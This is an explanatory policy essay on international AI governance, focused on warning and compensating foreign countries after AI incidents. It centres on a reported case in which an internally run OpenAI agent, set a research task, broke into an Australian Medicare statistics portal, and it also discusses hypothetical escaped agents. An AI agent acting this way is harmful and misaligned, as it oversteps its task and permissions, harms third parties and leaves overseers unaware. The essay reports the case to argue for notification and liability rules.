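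Britain hopes to achieve more as chair of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Of these, disclosure would help third countries most, if governments outside the G20 also received the information. Kenya, for example, has no G20 seat of its own and takes part only through the African Union.

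The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States and China could each block the compact, a power that most of the countries they endanger lack. President Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reports. The other members could adopt the compact without the United States, as they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 despite an American boycott. But it would protect other countries far less if it left out the country where most frontier AI is built.

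Voting rights in an international agency would not fully solve this problem. The IAEA guarantees 13 seats on its board to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and its general conference elects the other 22 members, who form a majority, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). But the board can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions and where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same structure could publicly report that a leading state was being reckless but could not force it to stop.

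Some middle powers could block more than any of these bodies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the memory used with them. Together, they could slow frontier AI in the United States. So far their leverage has mostly served American policy, as when the Netherlands restricted sales to China under American pressure. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so a threat to cut off supplies would not be very credible. They could more credibly demand early warnings and access to defensive AI in return for steady supplies. Canada has considered a different kind of coalition. According to BetaKit, its draft AI strategy included building a "multilateral alliance" for independence in AI.

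A right to delay would give other countries more influence than consultation alone, but not a veto. For example, a third of the world's governments, acting together, could have the right to hold back a model once, for up to six weeks, while the leading state answered their objections in writing. The leading state could plan for the delay in advance, and no single country could use the right to stop AI development. Article 11 of the prevention articles already contains a weaker version. During consultations requested by a country that received no notice, the state of origin must, if asked, suspend the activity for a reasonable period "where appropriate".

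## Warning other countries and repairing harm after an incident

In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its agents to research medical spending, and the agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government learned of this in September, from an email to a public mailbox. The damage was small, but the case shows how long it can take a country outside the AI race to hear about another country's accident. It also raises the question of what that country could claim if the damage were large.

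### How Australia found out

The clearest record is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June Canberra time, which was still 18 June in California.

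| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the breach on record (11 August in California) |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the mailbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre |
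| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

News reports, such as TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026), put the email 84 days after the breach, which would make it 30 days after the discovery. These figures use American dates for the breach and its discovery but the Australian date for the email. In a single time zone, the delays were 83 and 29 days.

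The agent obtained aggregate health statistics, internal file names and some other non-public files. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI data breach latest in long list of hacks in Australia*, 2026). OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence the agent had reached any credentials, such as passwords. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company later said the agent had retrieved some. An agency that believes its passwords are safe has little reason to change them, so the mistake could have mattered in a more sensitive system.

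OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the breach and sending the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to warn people even with partial information, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Some delay is understandable because OpenAI was searching billions of agent runs at the time, but a two-line message in August would have been enough for Services Australia to start checking the portal. OpenAI could also have told Marles in person. He met its head, Sam Altman, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces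 PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), about three weeks after the security team had recorded the breach.

There appears to be no public record of what the US government knew about the breach, or of any American official warning Australia. The government may not have known about the breach, because no federal law required OpenAI to report it.

### Australia's response

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up a taskforce and ordered a forensic investigation. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans a regulator that can punish AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. It is also considering a new offence for developers who don't take reasonable steps to stop their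 models from doing harm. The reporting duty might cover other misbehaviour by models as well as break-ins, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and will probably face no other penalty. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

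Such a law works if the company wants to keep doing business in the country. OpenAI would probably pay an Australian fine to keep its Australian customers, but Kenya is a much smaller market and would have less leverage with the same law. An Australian law also cannot require the American government to pass on a warning.

### Existing duties to warn

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention requires the state of origin to prepare contingency plans for emergencies, where appropriate together with the countries likely to be affected. Article 17 requires it to notify those countries of an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means at its disposal" and give them all the relevant information it has.

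An email to a public mailbox four weeks after discovery would clearly fail that standard. But Article 17 probably did not apply, because the articles cover only physical harm and the theft of some statistics is hardly an emergency. If the agent had shut down a hospital's equipment, Article 17 would arguably have applied, but the duty to warn would have fallen on the American government, not OpenAI. Without a reporting law, the government could honestly say that it had not known about the accident and so could not have warned anyone. Other countries would then have to argue that due diligence required it to find out.

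States wrote a much more precise rule after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not tell other countries about the explosion. Two days later, workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, found radioactive contamination that did not come from their own reactor. Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the new rule as the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States, the Soviet Union and China joined it.

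The convention applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's radiation safety. The state where it happens must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and exactly where. It must then send details such as the likely cause, the weather and any planned protective measures, and keep that information up to date. Every member names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

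The convention still depends on governments admitting their accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The radiation alerted other countries anyway, whereas a break-in by an AI agent may leave traces only in the victim's records and the developer's logs, and the victim may not know where to look. Other countries therefore depend on disclosure even more for AI incidents than for nuclear accidents.

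### What a rule for AI would need

A comparable rule for AI would need a trigger, a deadline, a named recipient and a duty on the state as well as on the company.

The duty could begin when a company has good reason to believe that its system has entered or damaged a foreign computer without permission. It should also begin when the company loses control of a system that can reach foreign networks, or learns that someone has used its model in a serious attack abroad. If the duty began only after proof of serious harm, as it does for loss of control under California's law, warnings would come too late. A low threshold will produce many trivial reports, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. A message to a website's owner would be enough for a few unwanted posts. Governments should hear about break-ins at public bodies, hospitals, banks and power companies.

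A first warning could be due within 24 hours of discovery and a fuller report within 72, with corrections as the company learns more. Companies can usually tell within a day which system an agent entered and when. In the Medicare case, this rule would have led to a warning by 13 August, four weeks before the email. But if the deadline runs from discovery, companies have an incentive not to look for breaches. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days, nearly twice as long as OpenAI then took to report it. Companies should therefore also have to search their agents' logs regularly, perhaps every week. These searches would be expensive but possible. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its own review, according to Information Age.

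Each country would have to name an office that can receive a warning at any hour and pass it to the right people. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, demanded that incident reports be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Australia is itself partly responsible for ensuring that reports go to the right place. Many countries, including Kenya, already have a national team for computer emergencies, so a shared directory of these teams would cost little.

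The company should have to tell its own government when it tells the victim, and that government should have to warn every other country likely to be affected. Only a government that receives reports from all its companies can see that several small incidents have the same cause. It can also reach countries where the company has no customers or contacts. But it might delay a warning to protect a favored domestic company or to use the flaw for its own purposes, so the company should not need its permission to warn the victim.

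Penalties also have to make hiding a breach more expensive than reporting it. Suppose a company would owe its victims $10 million if it reported a breach, and outsiders would discover an unreported breach one time in ten. Hiding the breach then costs the company an average of $1 million in compensation, plus a tenth of the penalty for hiding it, so the penalty has to exceed $90 million. According to HeadTopics, Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which should help. That protection should not extend to compensation, or a company could avoid compensating its victims by reporting on time.

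### Who pays after other kinds of accident

A state that breaches its duty of due diligence owes full reparation for the harm the breach causes, but a breach is hard to prove. For some dangerous activities, states have therefore agreed on rules or guidelines under which victims are compensated even if nobody did anything wrong.

| | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
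| Allocation-of-loss principles (2006) | The operator and its insurer first, then industry funds, then money that the state of origin arranges | That the activity caused significant damage | None fixed, but states may set one |
| Nuclear liability conventions | The plant's operator, with public money on top in some cases | That the accident caused the damage | Varies. The newer minimums are about $400 million under the Vienna Convention and €700 million under the Paris Convention |
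| Space Liability Convention (1972) | The launching state, even if a private company launched the object | That the object caused damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight | None |

The International Law Commission wrote the 2006 principles to complement its articles on prevention. They call for prompt and adequate compensation without proof of fault, compulsory insurance for operators of dangerous activities, and remedies for foreign victims at least as good as those for victims at home. In theory the principles suit AI well, but they are not binding and mostly describe what states "should" do.

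The nuclear liability conventions bind their members. They make the operator alone liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue. In return, the conventions usually cap the industry's liability, and victims normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. Some countries with nuclear plants, including China, have joined none of the conventions. The Soviet Union had joined none before Chernobyl, and no foreign government obtained compensation, even though contamination led Britain to restrict sheep sales from some farms until 2012.

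The United States and China have both joined the Space Liability Convention, the liability treaty most generous to victims. If a private American rocket falls on a house in Senegal, the US government owes compensation with no cap, however careful the company was. So neither country can consistently argue that a state should never pay for its companies' accidents.

The main precedent is the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor and broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars finding and removing radioactive debris. It claimed about six million, and complained that the Soviet Union had neither warned it nor answered its questions promptly. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid three million without admitting liability. Canada recovered about a fifth of its costs, even though everyone knew whose satellite it was and the 1972 Liability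 Convention required no proof of fault.

Finding out who is responsible can be hard even when an object falls from space. In December 2024 a metal ring weighing about half a tonne fell on a village in Kenya, and the country's space agency could not immediately say whose rocket it came from. This will often be harder with AI. Australia only knows that OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal because OpenAI said so.

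### What a foreign victim can get in American courts

Suppose an escaped agent disables a Nairobi hospital's computers and several patients die. The hospital and the patients' families could sue the developer in California. American courts let plaintiffs demand internal documents before trial, so they might obtain the company's logs, which would be hard to get any other way.

The judge might refuse to hear the case, though. American courts can dismiss a lawsuit if another country's courts would be much more convenient. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the families of people killed in a plane crash in Scotland sued the American manufacturers. The Supreme Court allowed the dismissal even though Scottish law was less favourable to the families. It said that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less weight. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984,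 American courts sent most of the claims against Union Carbide to India, where they ended in a settlement of $470 million. The Nairobi victims would have a somewhat better chance, since most of the witnesses and evidence would be in California.

If the case went ahead, the patients' families would normally have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the deaths. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a bank that lost a week's business would have a weaker case. The federal law against hacking also allows civil lawsuits, and it covers many computers abroad. But the plaintiff must show that someone intentionally gained access without permission, and it is unclear whether a company intends what its agent does. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain,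 especially for model developers.

A lawsuit against the American government for failing to regulate the company would fail, because the law that allows negligence claims against the government excludes those that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to every injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the mistake in the United States.

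The victims could instead sue in Kenya and ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, which it would generally do if the Kenyan court was fair and had jurisdiction over the company. They would then have to prove their case without the access to documents that American courts give. Congress could help them considerably by forbidding American judges to dismiss foreign victims' suits as inconvenient. This would also bring the United States closer to the equal treatment that the 2006 principles recommend.

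### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victims in Nairobi would not have to identify the precaution that the company neglected, which is very hard for outsiders. Strict liability also changes what a careful company does. Suppose a test is worth $5 million to the company but would cause an expected $8 million of harm to people abroad, even with all reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing for that harm, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $3 million, so it cancels the test.

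Victims still have to prove that the AI system caused their loss. If the company failed to keep its logs, a court could presume causation and let the company try to disprove it. European lawmakers have taken a similar approach to defective products, though they abandoned a separate directive on AI liability.

One objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful products. A company that sells a diagnostic model would pay for every patient it harmed but earn only a fraction of what the others gained, so it might not sell the model. Strict liability for every misuse of a downloadable model would probably end open releases, which poorer countries rely on because they are cheap. These are good reasons to restrict strict liability to escapes, break-ins and similar accidents, where the victims never chose to use the system. Bad medical advice could remain under ordinary negligence law.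 Open models are a harder case, because they can do great damage and their developers can't take them back. Strict liability could apply if the developer published a model that had failed a test for dangerous abilities.

### An international compensation fund

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that national liability systems will increasingly fail victims of AI because development, deployment and harm often happen in different countries. For example, a firm in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is not. Private insurance is also weakest in the countries that would need it most. Tran looks to nuclear power, vaccines, finance and the environment for principles that could apply to AI, including strict liability,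 channelling and pooled compensation funds. Tran does not design an institution, since countries racing each other are unlikely to agree on a binding one.

Unlike a lawsuit, a fund could pay a hospital as soon as the hospital shows that an AI system caused the damage, even if nobody can tell whose system it was. This matters particularly for AI. The fund could then try to recover the money from the company responsible.

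Funds of this kind exist for oil spills and vaccine side effects. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into an international fund for tanker spills, though its limits can be far too low. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available, while Spanish courts put the damage at about €1.6 billion. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the vaccine programme COVAX compensated people in 92 poorer countries for serious side effects, without requiring proof of fault, and paid for this with a small levy on each dose. For a death, it offered roughly twelve times the country's yearly economic output per person, or about $25,000 in Kenya.

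If frontier AI companies with combined annual sales of $100 billion paid 1% of those sales into a fund each year, it would hold $10 billion after ten years without a claim. That would cover 1,000 deaths at the American figure of $10 million per death, or 400,000 at COVAX's rate for Kenya, so the payment per death needs as much attention as the size of the fund.

A levy on sales also charges careful and careless companies at the same rate, so the fund could charge more to companies with poor audit results or late incident reports. American nuclear operators already insure each other more simply. After a large accident, each must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available in total. A similar rule for AI companies would give each one a reason to worry about its competitors' safety, and perhaps to report dangerous practices.

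Tran asks what would justify using public money to cover the risks of private technology that may not benefit the public as vaccines do. The best justification for a leading state is that it wants the power that comes with the lead and is the only government able to control the companies. Without waiting for China, the United States could require its companies to insure foreign victims, with a government guarantee for larger losses. This would cost money but take hardly any time, so competition with a rival is a poor reason to refuse.

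### Harm that no payment can repair

If a pandemic killed a million people, compensation at $10 million each would come to $10 trillion, and a $10 billion fund would cover only 0.1% of it. No insurer could pay that much either. Liability also deters much less at this scale, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A company with $50 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $50 billion accident as a $10 trillion one.

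In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed, as a partial remedy, that courts award punitive damages after a small accident that could have been far worse, with the amount reflecting the larger danger. For example, a system might have a 1% chance of an accident that costs $100 million and a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 million from the small accident and $100 million from the disaster. To make the company bear all of it, a court would have to charge $10.1 billion after the small accident.

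The proposal would make companies take near-disasters seriously. But the court would need an estimate of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates would differ by factors of a thousand. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in this example they are a hundred times the compensation. Congress could impose a fine or a safety levy instead.

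Another objection is that any fixed price lets companies treat strangers' deaths as a business expense. The 2006 principles partly avoid this problem because they keep the duty to prevent harm. A state that has arranged compensation must still stop an activity that is too dangerous, just as an insured driver may not drive drunk.

For the worst risks, money is more useful before an accident than after it. A fund could pay for backup systems at hospitals in Nairobi, for laboratories that detect new pathogens early, and for stocks of protective masks. None of this would help much against a lasting loss of control over AI.
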